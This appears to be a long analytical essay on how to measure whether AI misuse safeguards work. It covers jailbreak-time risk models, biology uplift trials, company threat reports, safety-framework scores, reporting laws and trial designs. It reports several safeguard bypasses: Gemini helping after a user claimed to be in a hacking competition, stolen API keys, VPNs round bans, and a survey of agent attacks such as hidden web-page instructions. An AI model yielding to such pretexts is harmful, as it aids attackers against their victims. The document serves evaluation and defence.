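An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they work. If the safeguard takes 10 weeks to defeat, someone who works for 20 weeks has the same chance of success as someone who works for 10 weeks with an unguarded model. In symbols, p_guarded(t) = p_unguarded(t − E), where t is the total time spent and E is the time lost to the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues use a more general version that lets E vary between attackers and grow with the number of requests, then averages the result over how long different attackers are willing to work.

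Suppose there are five attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and a success kills 100,000 people. Each week of useful work adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success if the attackers have no AI, and 0.1 points if they have an unguarded model. All of these numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.4% | 2,000 | None |
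| Unguarded model | 2% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Model with a ten-week safeguard | 1% | 5,000 | 3,000 |

The safeguard prevents 5,000 expected deaths a year, although the guarded model still adds 3,000. Halving or doubling one input at a time shows how much each assumption matters:

| Change | Deaths added by the guarded model |
|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 |
| The safeguard takes 5 weeks to defeat instead of 10 | 5,500 |
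| There are 10 attempts a year instead of 5 | 6,000 |
| Attackers work for 40 weeks instead of 20 | 11,000 |

The attackers' patience matters most here, because all 20 of the extra weeks come after they have defeated the safeguard. Patience is also one of the hardest inputs to measure. A red team can measure how long a safeguard takes to defeat, but the developer has to ask experts to estimate how long an attacker would keep going.

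Attackers also differ in patience. Suppose four of the five give up after 12 weeks and the fifth continues for 52, so the average is still 20 weeks. The safeguard cuts each impatient attacker's chance of success from 1.2% to 0.2%, but the patient attacker's only from 5.2% to 4.2%. The patient attacker then accounts for 84% of the remaining risk.

Attackers' patience matters less if the safeguard keeps slowing them down. If they had to spend a week getting past the safeguard for every useful week, doubling their patience from 20 weeks to 40 would raise the added deaths to 6,000 instead of 11,000. This is a good reason to fix weaknesses continually, as the imaginary developer does every 24 hours, rather than rely on one strong barrier.

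### How fast the developer has to respond

A safeguard's protection can disappear suddenly if someone finds and shares a general way around it. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to use the model. The developer promises to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access, which leaves a margin of two months. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's settings.

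In the invented example above, suppose the developer's limit is 4,000 added deaths a year. After the safeguard fails, the added risk rises by 500 a month, from 3,000 to the unguarded level of 8,000. It reaches the limit after two months, so the developer has to respond before then.

The simulation assumes, however, that news of the failure doesn't attract more attackers. If attempts doubled to ten a year, the added risk would rise steadily toward 18,000 instead of 8,000 over the same ten months. It would cross the limit in about 20 days, before the developer had responded. The method also fails for any harm that an attacker could complete within days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

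They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally better than no model. That seems right if developers use the model to find out which assumptions need better evidence. If they reported a single risk figure from it without a range, they would greatly overstate what anyone knows.

### Two studies of novices

How much a model helps is easier to study than how long an attacker would persist. Two studies from early 2026 tested people with little biology experience and reached seemingly opposite results.

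*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people worked without instruction on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

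Only four people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are consistent with any effect from a drop of about 10 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of 7. The 10-point increase in GovAI's scenario is just outside that range, though GovAI considered a different population and task.

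The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through the tasks. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

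Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the ratio of accuracy. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

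That study was only partly randomized. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without models. The other ten alternated between the two, which accounts for differences in ability but is less reliable than assigning each task at random. Even so, the gain was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets of problems.

### Why the results differ

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the laboratory study's interval excludes a gain as large as three and a half times. The tasks were also very different. A participant can score on a written test by copying a model's answer, but can't keep cells alive that way. On many of the computer tasks, the models did better alone than when a novice was using them. In the laboratory, participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because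 it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

The one exception in the computer study, a long virology problem, also fits this explanation. Participants received the key scientific paper in advance, and those with models scored 0.53 while those without scored 0.58, not a significant difference. Models may help novices most when the main obstacle is finding and understanding information, and less once they have that information.

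The laboratory result is more relevant to the risk of an attack, since an attacker has to make something work. But it doesn't set an upper limit on what today's models could contribute, because both studies used models from 2025. Hong and colleagues also provided a stocked laboratory and broke the work into separate tasks, so they didn't test whether anyone could manage a whole project alone.

### What the 89.6% says about safeguards

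Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. They conclude that existing protections hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it counts everyone whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, which could include people who met a refusal but didn't mention it.

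Most of the models in the study also came from a generation for which companies had claimed strong biology safeguards weren't necessary. AI Lab Watch notes that the companies said Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of that generation lacked dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, but only 11% of participants used it. The 89.6% figure is therefore little evidence about the filters developers have added since.

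The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. They didn't compare the two by giving some participants refusals and others false answers. A false answer could also mislead a vaccine researcher whom the filter mistook for an attacker.

### The same model with and without its safeguards

Both studies estimate how much a model helps people, but neither measures how much a safeguard reduces that help. Hong and colleagues turned the safety classifiers off for everyone in the group with models. Zhang and colleagues compared people with and without models. To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers would have to give one group a model with its filters on and another group the same model with them off. A third group with only the internet would show how much of the model's help the filters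 removed.

Anthropic's uplift tests for its September system card didn't make this comparison either, since participants generally used a version of the model without safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard design with three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. This design would measure the model's contribution better than many earlier studies did, but it would not isolate the effect of a safeguard.

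A trial comparing how novices perform with the filters on and off would have to be larger than the laboratory trial. If 15% completed a task with the filters off and 5% with them on, researchers would need about 140 people in each group, nearly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could start with harmless written tasks and a filter retrained to block those instead of dangerous ones. This would be cheaper and safer, but it would test a stand-in for the real filter.

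Vaccaro and colleagues also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, then testing whether the results rule out an effect that large. By the same rule, a small trial that found no significant difference between people using a model with filters and people using one without would not show whether the filters work.

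### If attackers can use another model

A filter protects nobody if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The most obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. People who run a model on their own computers can easily disable its safeguards. A stolen model would have the same effect if the thieves published it, so a developer's security against theft matters as much as its filters.

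In the invented example, the safeguard's value depends on how good the best alternative is:

| Best alternative | Expected deaths with the safeguard | Expected deaths without it | Prevented by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Open-weight model, half as helpful | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Open-weight model, 80% as helpful | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Open-weight model, equally helpful | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |

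A safeguard can still save lives when attackers have a somewhat worse alternative. An open-weight model that is half as helpful gives an attacker no more help than the guarded model does, so the safeguard still prevents 5,000 deaths. It would prevent fewer only if the open-weight model were more helpful than that.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The relevant gap here is the one in biology, which could be longer or shorter. An open-weight model might write worse software than closed models but explain laboratory methods just as well.

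The choice of baseline can also make a company's record look better without making anyone safer. If the internet is the only alternative, the guarded model adds 3,000 expected deaths to a baseline of 2,000. Once a half-as-helpful open-weight model is available, the baseline rises to 5,000 and the guarded model adds none. A company that reports only what its own model adds could then claim to have eliminated the risk, even though the expected total is still 5,000 deaths.

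### When a rival releases an unguarded model

Some companies' safety policies allow them to change their own safeguards in response to what competitors do. AI Lab Watch quoted three such clauses in about August 2025:

| Company | What the policy allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adjusting its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them | Confirm the release, don't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
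| Anthropic | Lowering its required safeguards if a rival's model poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | Making its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None stated in the clause |

The argument for these clauses comes from the last row of the earlier table. If a rival's unguarded model is just as helpful to attackers, one company's filter stops no attacks and still blocks legitimate scientists. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival adds little in that case, because any filter is more protective than none.

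Standards could fall and not recover. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One has a ten-week safeguard, and the other releases its model with a four-week one. Attackers will choose the model with the weaker safeguard, so the first company can reduce its own to five weeks without increasing the expected deaths, which are already 8,000. If the second company later strengthens its safeguard to ten weeks, attackers will switch to the first company's model. Expected deaths are then 7,500, instead of the 5,000 expected if both companies had ten-week safeguards. None of the quoted clauses requires a company to restore its safeguards once its rival has improved.

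*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 companies' policies and raised a similar concern. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry over time. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a fixed limit, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was responding sensibly to a rival or lowering its standards.

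### The argument for delay

Even if open-weight models eventually catch up, a filter can prevent harm until they do. Suppose the best open-weight model stays no more than half as helpful as the company's model for six months and then becomes equally helpful. In the invented example, the filter prevents 2,500 expected deaths in those six months and none afterward. If the company then releases a better model, the filter on that model can prevent harm again.

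One objection is that a patient attacker would wait six months, so the filter would only delay the harm. Some attackers would probably lose interest or attract police attention during the wait, but the most patient ones matter most in the safety-case calculation.

Delay is more valuable if other people use the time to improve defenses. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and governments could prepare to contain outbreaks sooner. As Clymer and colleagues point out, these measures make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do. They therefore also protect against people who use open-weight or stolen models. If better preparation halved the deaths from a successful attack, an equally helpful open-weight model would lead to 5,000 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000.

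Filters can also slow that defensive work. As of August 2026, Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, which would include much of the work on vaccines and treatments. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to other models with looser safeguards. The case for delay depends partly on how quickly programs like this admit defenders and how reliably they keep attackers out.

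## What companies publish, withhold and must report

Publication bias is probably a worse problem for AI safeguards than it was for cameras. A police force could withhold an embarrassing evaluation, but researchers could often interview residents, ask hospitals for their records or visit the streets. An AI company runs the safeguard, holds the data, chooses the measure and decides which results to publish. Funnel plots can reveal that camera studies are missing, but they don't help when a company has published only one result.

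### The best of twenty tests

Suppose a company adds a fraud warning that does nothing. It runs 20 tests, each comparing 500 users who see the warning with 500 who don't, and on average 50 people in each group lose money to fraud. In most tests, the two groups will differ by no more than 9 or 10 victims, purely by chance. Over all 20 tests, the differences will roughly cancel out. But the best test will typically show about 41 victims with the warning and 59 without it, which looks like a 30% reduction.

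If a company runs 20 tests of a safeguard that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. If the company publishes only that test, its conclusion will be false even though every number in the announcement is accurate.

The same selection can happen within a single trial that tracks several kinds of harm, as with the camera studies that tracked several types of crime. Outsiders could spot it only if the company had listed its planned tests in advance.

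A company can have good reasons to withhold details about its safeguards. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that American law forbids deliberately generating child sexual abuse material, even to test a filter. Developers therefore report testing with harmless substitutes or not testing at all. People who seek this material also work together to get around safeguards, so publishing exactly what a filter looks for could help them. But a company can keep a filter's trigger words secret and still publish how many tests it ran and how many failed.

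### An experiment that Meta didn't publish

The best-known recent example of a technology company withholding an unwelcome result concerns social media, not AI. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, Meta began Project Mercury in 2020 to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others.

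According to the filings, Meta then ended the work without publishing the result, and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the result. Some employees disagreed. One worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that had learned cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it had worked for years to make its products safer. The objection to the method has some merit, because people knew they had given up Facebook, and those who expected to feel better may have said that they did. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which of Meta's documents to quote. But Meta could have published the study and explained its flaws, or run a better one. Dropping a study after seeing its result creates publication bias even if the criticisms are sincere, unless the company is equally strict with results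 it likes.

If the filings are accurate, Meta's conduct shows that a company can run an experiment on its own users, get an unwelcome result and keep it from the public for five years. It doesn't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has withheld the results of a safeguard test, and there is little equivalent evidence about AI companies.

### What a banned account shows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people who misuse their models. These reports typically describe who the users seemed to be and what they asked for, and note that the company banned their accounts. They are useful to other companies and to the police, and they disclose some failures that a company interested only in reassuring people would have left out. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals used Claude in a series of data thefts, including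 one of more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

Still, a collection of cases like Anthropic's threat reports can't show how well the safeguards work. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and the reports include only cases in which it found the user. In August 2025, Anthropic called its measures against misuse "generally effective", but the threat reports can't support that claim unless Anthropic also knows how much misuse it missed.

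Companies that publish counts of banned accounts also leave out the total number of accounts that misused the model, so readers can't tell what share was caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those would be 80% of the accounts that misused Claude in this way if there were 1,040 in total, but 1% if there were 83,200.

Percentages based on banned accounts have a similar problem, because they cover only the users a company caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned used AI to make attack tools such as malware. If requests for malware are easier to detect than requests for polite but fraudulent emails, malware will make up a larger share of the bans than of the misuse.

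One person or organization can hold many accounts, so the number of banned accounts doesn't show how many actors were banned. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic said the exchanges came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts meant to collect Claude's answers as training data for another model. If Anthropic is right, banning that one actor could add four times as many accounts to Anthropic's total as a year of cyber bans.

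Companies could estimate the total number of malicious accounts from data they already have. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through its own tools and staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Suppose partners independently identify 100 malicious accounts, 60 of which the company's tools had already flagged. The tools would then seem to catch about 60% of malicious accounts, so if they had correctly flagged 600 in total, there would be about 1,000. The true number would probably be higher, because the partners and the tools are both likely to notice the clumsiest users first, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than the number of bans.

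In its report, Anthropic described only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which Claude's answers were copied to train another model. It found plenty of misuse on the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may explain the difference, but it may also be that fewer people had access to these models, that they had been available for less time or that Anthropic missed the misuse. Comparing each model's rate of confirmed misuse per million conversations over the same months would help separate these explanations.

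### Refused users who carried on

In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. OpenAI, which linked the user to Chinese law enforcement, reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that about two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

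If OpenAI had only counted refusals, it would have recorded this one as a success. It learned otherwise only because the user returned with the progress report.

The refusal may still have made the campaign worse, but the evidence can't show whether it did. The campaign drew a small audience. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular image it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user's report, social media companies removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals could explain the small audience even if ChatGPT's refusal had no effect.

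In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that Gemini had refused to help a user with links to China find weaknesses in a computer system. The user then claimed to be in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped.

Several OpenAI reports describe people who combine models or return after being exposed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the operators of a returning influence campaign, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI (2025) reassessed another campaign, Stop News, which it had first reported in October 2024. In August 2025, the campaign's main X account had only 172 followers, but one of its TikTok videos had 63,300 views.

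It can be hard to tell whether someone has returned after being caught. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an account on X that shared images previously posted by a campaign OpenAI had exposed eight months earlier. OpenAI thought the shared images were too little evidence to prove a connection. The people behind the newer campaign had also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China.

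Companies try to keep banned users out. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to scams in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The number of accounts blocked would be a proxy for reduced harm. A better measure would be how many of the banned scammers were using ChatGPT again a month later, and the best would be whether they had fewer victims.

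Attackers may not need their own accounts. Anthropic reports that one hacktivist, a hacker with political aims, worked for a month entirely through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Another group automatically switched to its victims' keys whenever it found some. Banning accounts the attackers had opened would have done little to stop either.

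That second group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed. This is better evidence of protection than a count of bans, because the group tried hard and didn't get what it wanted. But it covers only one group and only the attempts Anthropic detected.

### Reach, victims and the effect of a ban

OpenAI sometimes tries to measure more than bans. It rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for the greatest impact. It gave the two campaigns in its June 2026 report the lowest rating. The scale is a better proxy than the number of accounts banned, because a campaign that nobody sees is unlikely to change anyone's mind. But it only measures how far a campaign spread, which doesn't show what the ban achieved.

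In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign in Latin America in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI rated the campaign 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. The Russians had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), they ran a fake research center, and much of what it published was original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Losing ChatGPT might have slowed the Russians' paperwork but left the research center running.

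OpenAI's February report gives a similar reason to doubt how much bans achieve. Among social media posts that a Russian network wrote with ChatGPT in the same batch, some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, closing the ChatGPT accounts would not remove the main cause of the campaign's reach.

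For fraud, the obvious outcome measure is the number of victims. In the same report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. That estimate comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify their claims about their income. Once OpenAI closes the accounts, it can no longer see what the scammers are doing, so an evaluator would need police or bank records to find out whether the number of victims fell. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-assisted crime is.

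### Safety frameworks don't demand proof

Companies could commit in advance to showing that their safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues checked the 12 companies' safety frameworks for this commitment in the same assessment that found no company had clearly defined how much risk it would accept.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it, 25% if it gives limited information, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The final score is a weighted average in which four areas of risk management count equally. One researcher scored each section first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

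Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria closest to proof did especially badly:

| What the framework should include | Best score of any company |
|---|---|
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% (six companies) |
| Verification of those safeguards by outsiders | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |
| A measurable target, such as fewer than 1% of attacks succeeding | 10% or less |
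| Proof that security against theft of the model is sufficient | 50% (Amazon) |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% |

The last row matters most for publication bias. If a company can influence what outside evaluators report, hiring them doesn't remove the selection problem. The zeros mean only that no company had promised not to interfere, not that any had interfered.

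A low score is not evidence that a safeguard fails. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and a company could test its filters carefully without having promised to, or break a promise it had made. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document describing a model and its test results, even though its framework had committed it to sharing results. The assessment also used Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

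The scores are also open to some disagreement. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that, as they disclose, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They gave Meta 21%, while another assessment, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave it 5%. But a company would have had to do little to score above 25% for proof, so the finding that no framework required a convincing demonstration doesn't depend on small differences in judgment.

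### Safeguards that nobody tested against the attack

The research literature also has gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, such as malicious instructions hidden on a web page that the agent reads. It listed 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, and found 660 pairs in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack.

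| What the sources showed | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Not evaluated | 382 | 57.9% |
| Evaluated, limited protection | 139 | 21.1% |
| Evaluated, partial protection | 107 | 16.2% |
| Evaluated, strong protection | 32 | 4.8% |

For more than half the pairs, a source proposed a safeguard against an attack without testing it on that attack. Some of these safeguards may work well, so the table does not show that only 5% of safeguards are effective. Of the 278 pairs that researchers tested, 11.5% showed strong protection.

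Even that figure may be too low or too high, because publication bias can work in both directions. Teams that invent a safeguard want to show that it works, while teams that invent an attack want to show that existing safeguards don't stop it, and may test only a few weak ones. One paper in the review introduced a way to plant false information in an agent's reference documents and tested it against two defenses. Both offered only limited protection, but someone trying to defend the agent might have chosen better ones.

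The percentage also depends on how the reviewers divided up the material. Working separately, one reviewer listed 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 entries matched before they settled their differences. The survey covers work published up to July 2026 rather than what companies have deployed, so a company may have tested some of the 382 pairs privately, in which case outsiders can't learn from the results.

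### What the law makes companies record

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but several laws now require companies to keep or hand over information. The table describes the laws as legislators adopted them.

| Law | What it produces | When | Outcome or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents | Since January 1, 2026 | Outcome, but mainly for rare and severe harm |
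| California's SB 243 | Yearly counts of crisis referrals by companion chatbots | Reports start July 1, 2027 | Proxy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | Outcome, but mainly for rare and severe harm |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Frameworks, test results and reports of serious incidents | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Both |
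| EU Digital Services Act | Internal platform data for approved researchers | Since October 29, 2025 | Either, depending on the request |

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include injuries or deaths after a company loses control of a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Reports of deaths and injuries measure outcomes, but most years should bring none. As with biological attacks, a count of zero could reflect either good safeguards or good luck. The law doesn't require developers to count everyday fraud or harassment.

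Under the law, a company can also be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it's unclear what would count as a violation. This could improve compliance, but it could also encourage vagueness, because a company can break a promise to keep successful attacks below 1% but not a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards. xAI removed specific danger thresholds from its draft framework before releasing the final version in August 2025. The governor hadn't yet signed SB 53, so companies already had other reasons to be vague.

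New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Its shorter reporting deadline will get information to officials sooner but doesn't change what companies count.

SB 243, which deals with more common harm, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service in the previous year. Like OpenAI's count of hotline displays, this number could rise just because more distressed people were using the chatbot, or because it had started showing a hotline to anyone who mentioned feeling tired.

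The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. This could produce outcome data on the harms that chatbot safeguards are supposed to prevent, but companies can only report incidents they learn about. A hospital that treats a teenager for self-harm doesn't usually know what the teenager said to a chatbot, and wouldn't normally tell the chatbot's developer. A rise in reported incidents could therefore just mean that companies had started looking harder for them.

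Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, along with evidence about their models' risks and safeguards. Much of that evidence consists of proxies, such as the results of simulated attacks. The AI Office sees more than the public does, so it could notice if a company had advertised only its best results, but outside researchers would still be unable to check the figures.

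None of these four laws requires a comparison group, so even a complete count of deaths wouldn't show how many a safeguard had prevented.

The Digital Services Act lets outside researchers, rather than the company, choose the question. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They could ask for the number of people who saw each sexual deepfake before and after a new filter was introduced, or compare countries that got the filter at different times. The research must concern risks to the EU, and a platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

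This right covers Grok's activity on X, but it applies to a separate chatbot only if the European Commission designates that service as large enough. The right also depends on enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X rejected the request from Fontana and colleagues around the same time.

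## How to test a deployed safeguard

The better camera studies counted crime in places with and without cameras, and checked whether it had moved. Most studies of AI safeguards have done only part of this:

| Case | What researchers counted | Compared with | Displacement tracked? | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Recorded crimes | Areas without cameras | Often, in nearby areas | Police |
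| Warnings on decoy sites | Attempts to enter | A random group with no warning | No | Researchers |
| Pornhub's chatbot | Searches for listed terms | Months with the chatbot off | No | Pornhub's owner |
| Google's new warning | Repeat searches | Countries without the warning | Not beyond Google | Google |
| Limits on Grok | Sexualized or non-consensual images | Nothing | No | X, though outsiders collected public posts |
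| Closure of MrDeepfakes | Posts on three other sites | Other subforums on those sites | Yes, but without the posts lost in the closure | Researchers |
| ChatGPT's crisis protections | Replies that broke OpenAI's guidelines | Earlier models | No | OpenAI |
| Biology filters | Tasks that novices completed with a model | Novices without a model, not a model without filters | No | Researchers |

When companies and their partners hold the data, even simple counts can be unreliable. Scanlan and colleagues report that the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that ran Pornhub's chatbot, counted 2.77 million sessions over the trial. The site's owner counted 2.19 million in its web analytics, but its exported records showed 2.79 million appearances in just 12 months of that period. The chat logs were available for only 30 days, so the evaluators never saw most of them. Companies and evaluators should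 agree before launch on what to record and how long to keep it.

### Where the camera model fits and where it fails

The basic method of the camera studies also works for AI, which is in some ways easier to study. Software can show a warning to only half its users, whereas a city can't hide a street camera from half the people on the street. AI systems also record their own use in detail. Bland's *Beyond Responsible AI* calls some police AI tools unusually measurable for these reasons, but warns that the vendor may own the data or that the data may have little to do with anything important.

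The biggest difference between testing a chatbot safeguard and testing a street camera is that no one keeps an independent record of harm from chatbots. People report burglaries to the police whether or not their street has a camera. For self-harm, the closest equivalent is hospital data. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* tracked visits from 2021 to 2025 using data that American emergency departments send to a national surveillance program. Researchers could use these records to test a chatbot safeguard, but only if they knew which patients or regions had it.

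AI safeguards also change much faster than cameras. Pornhub's warning ran unaltered for 14 months, then the site made four changes to the warning and chatbot within 12 weeks, and Scanlan and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to "pin" the model version, or keep it fixed, during a trial. That works for a short experiment, but a company can't leave a known hole in a filter for six months just to keep the filter unchanged for a study. It could instead test the filter together with its repairs, and release unrelated updates to every group on the same day.

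Thieves adapt to cameras too, which may be why the benefit in Newark faded. But ways past a chatbot's filter can spread faster, because someone who finds one can post it for thousands of people to copy within hours, while a thief who finds a blind spot usually tells a few friends. A result from the first month may not hold in the third, so measurement has to continue after attackers have had time to learn.

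### Random assignment

The strongest test is to give the safeguard to some users at random and count harm in both groups. A company can do this when its software can treat users separately and researchers can trace harm to one group or the other. Tracing was easy in the decoy-site experiments because the outcome was a click by the same person who saw the warning. Fraud is harder to trace because the victim is someone else, who may never learn which chatbot wrote the email.

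Displacement can also occur between the two groups. Suppose fraudsters in each half of a company's accounts would commit 100 frauds a month. A filter on one half stops none of them, but 20 move to the other half because the fraudsters switch accounts. The company then counts 80 frauds with the filter and 120 without it. The filter appears to cut fraud by a third, but the total is still 200. The comparison can also understate the filter's benefit if news of it scares off fraudsters in the unfiltered half.

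Researchers can reduce both problems by randomizing whole schools, cities or regions. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends this whenever an algorithm can't be confined to particular individuals in a group. However, it makes the results less precise. A trial with 40 regions may include millions of people, but it has only 40 units to randomize, so a local scandal in one region can noticeably affect the result.

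### Releasing a safeguard in random order

A company that plans to give everyone a safeguard can still randomize the order in which regions get it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. The company can then compare regions that have the safeguard with those still waiting, and compare each region with its own results from before the rollout.

Suicide prevention researchers have planned trials like this that measure outcomes from official records. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* was designed to detect a 20% fall in suicides in Noord-Brabant, a province with 365 suicides in 2017. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes an Australian trial in four communities that would count suicide attempts from ambulance, emergency department and hospital admission records. The trial would also check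 whether attempts had changed by a similar amount in the rest of New South Wales.

The comparison ends when the last region gets the safeguard. A company that finishes the rollout in two months can't learn whether the benefit lasts for a year or takes a year to appear.

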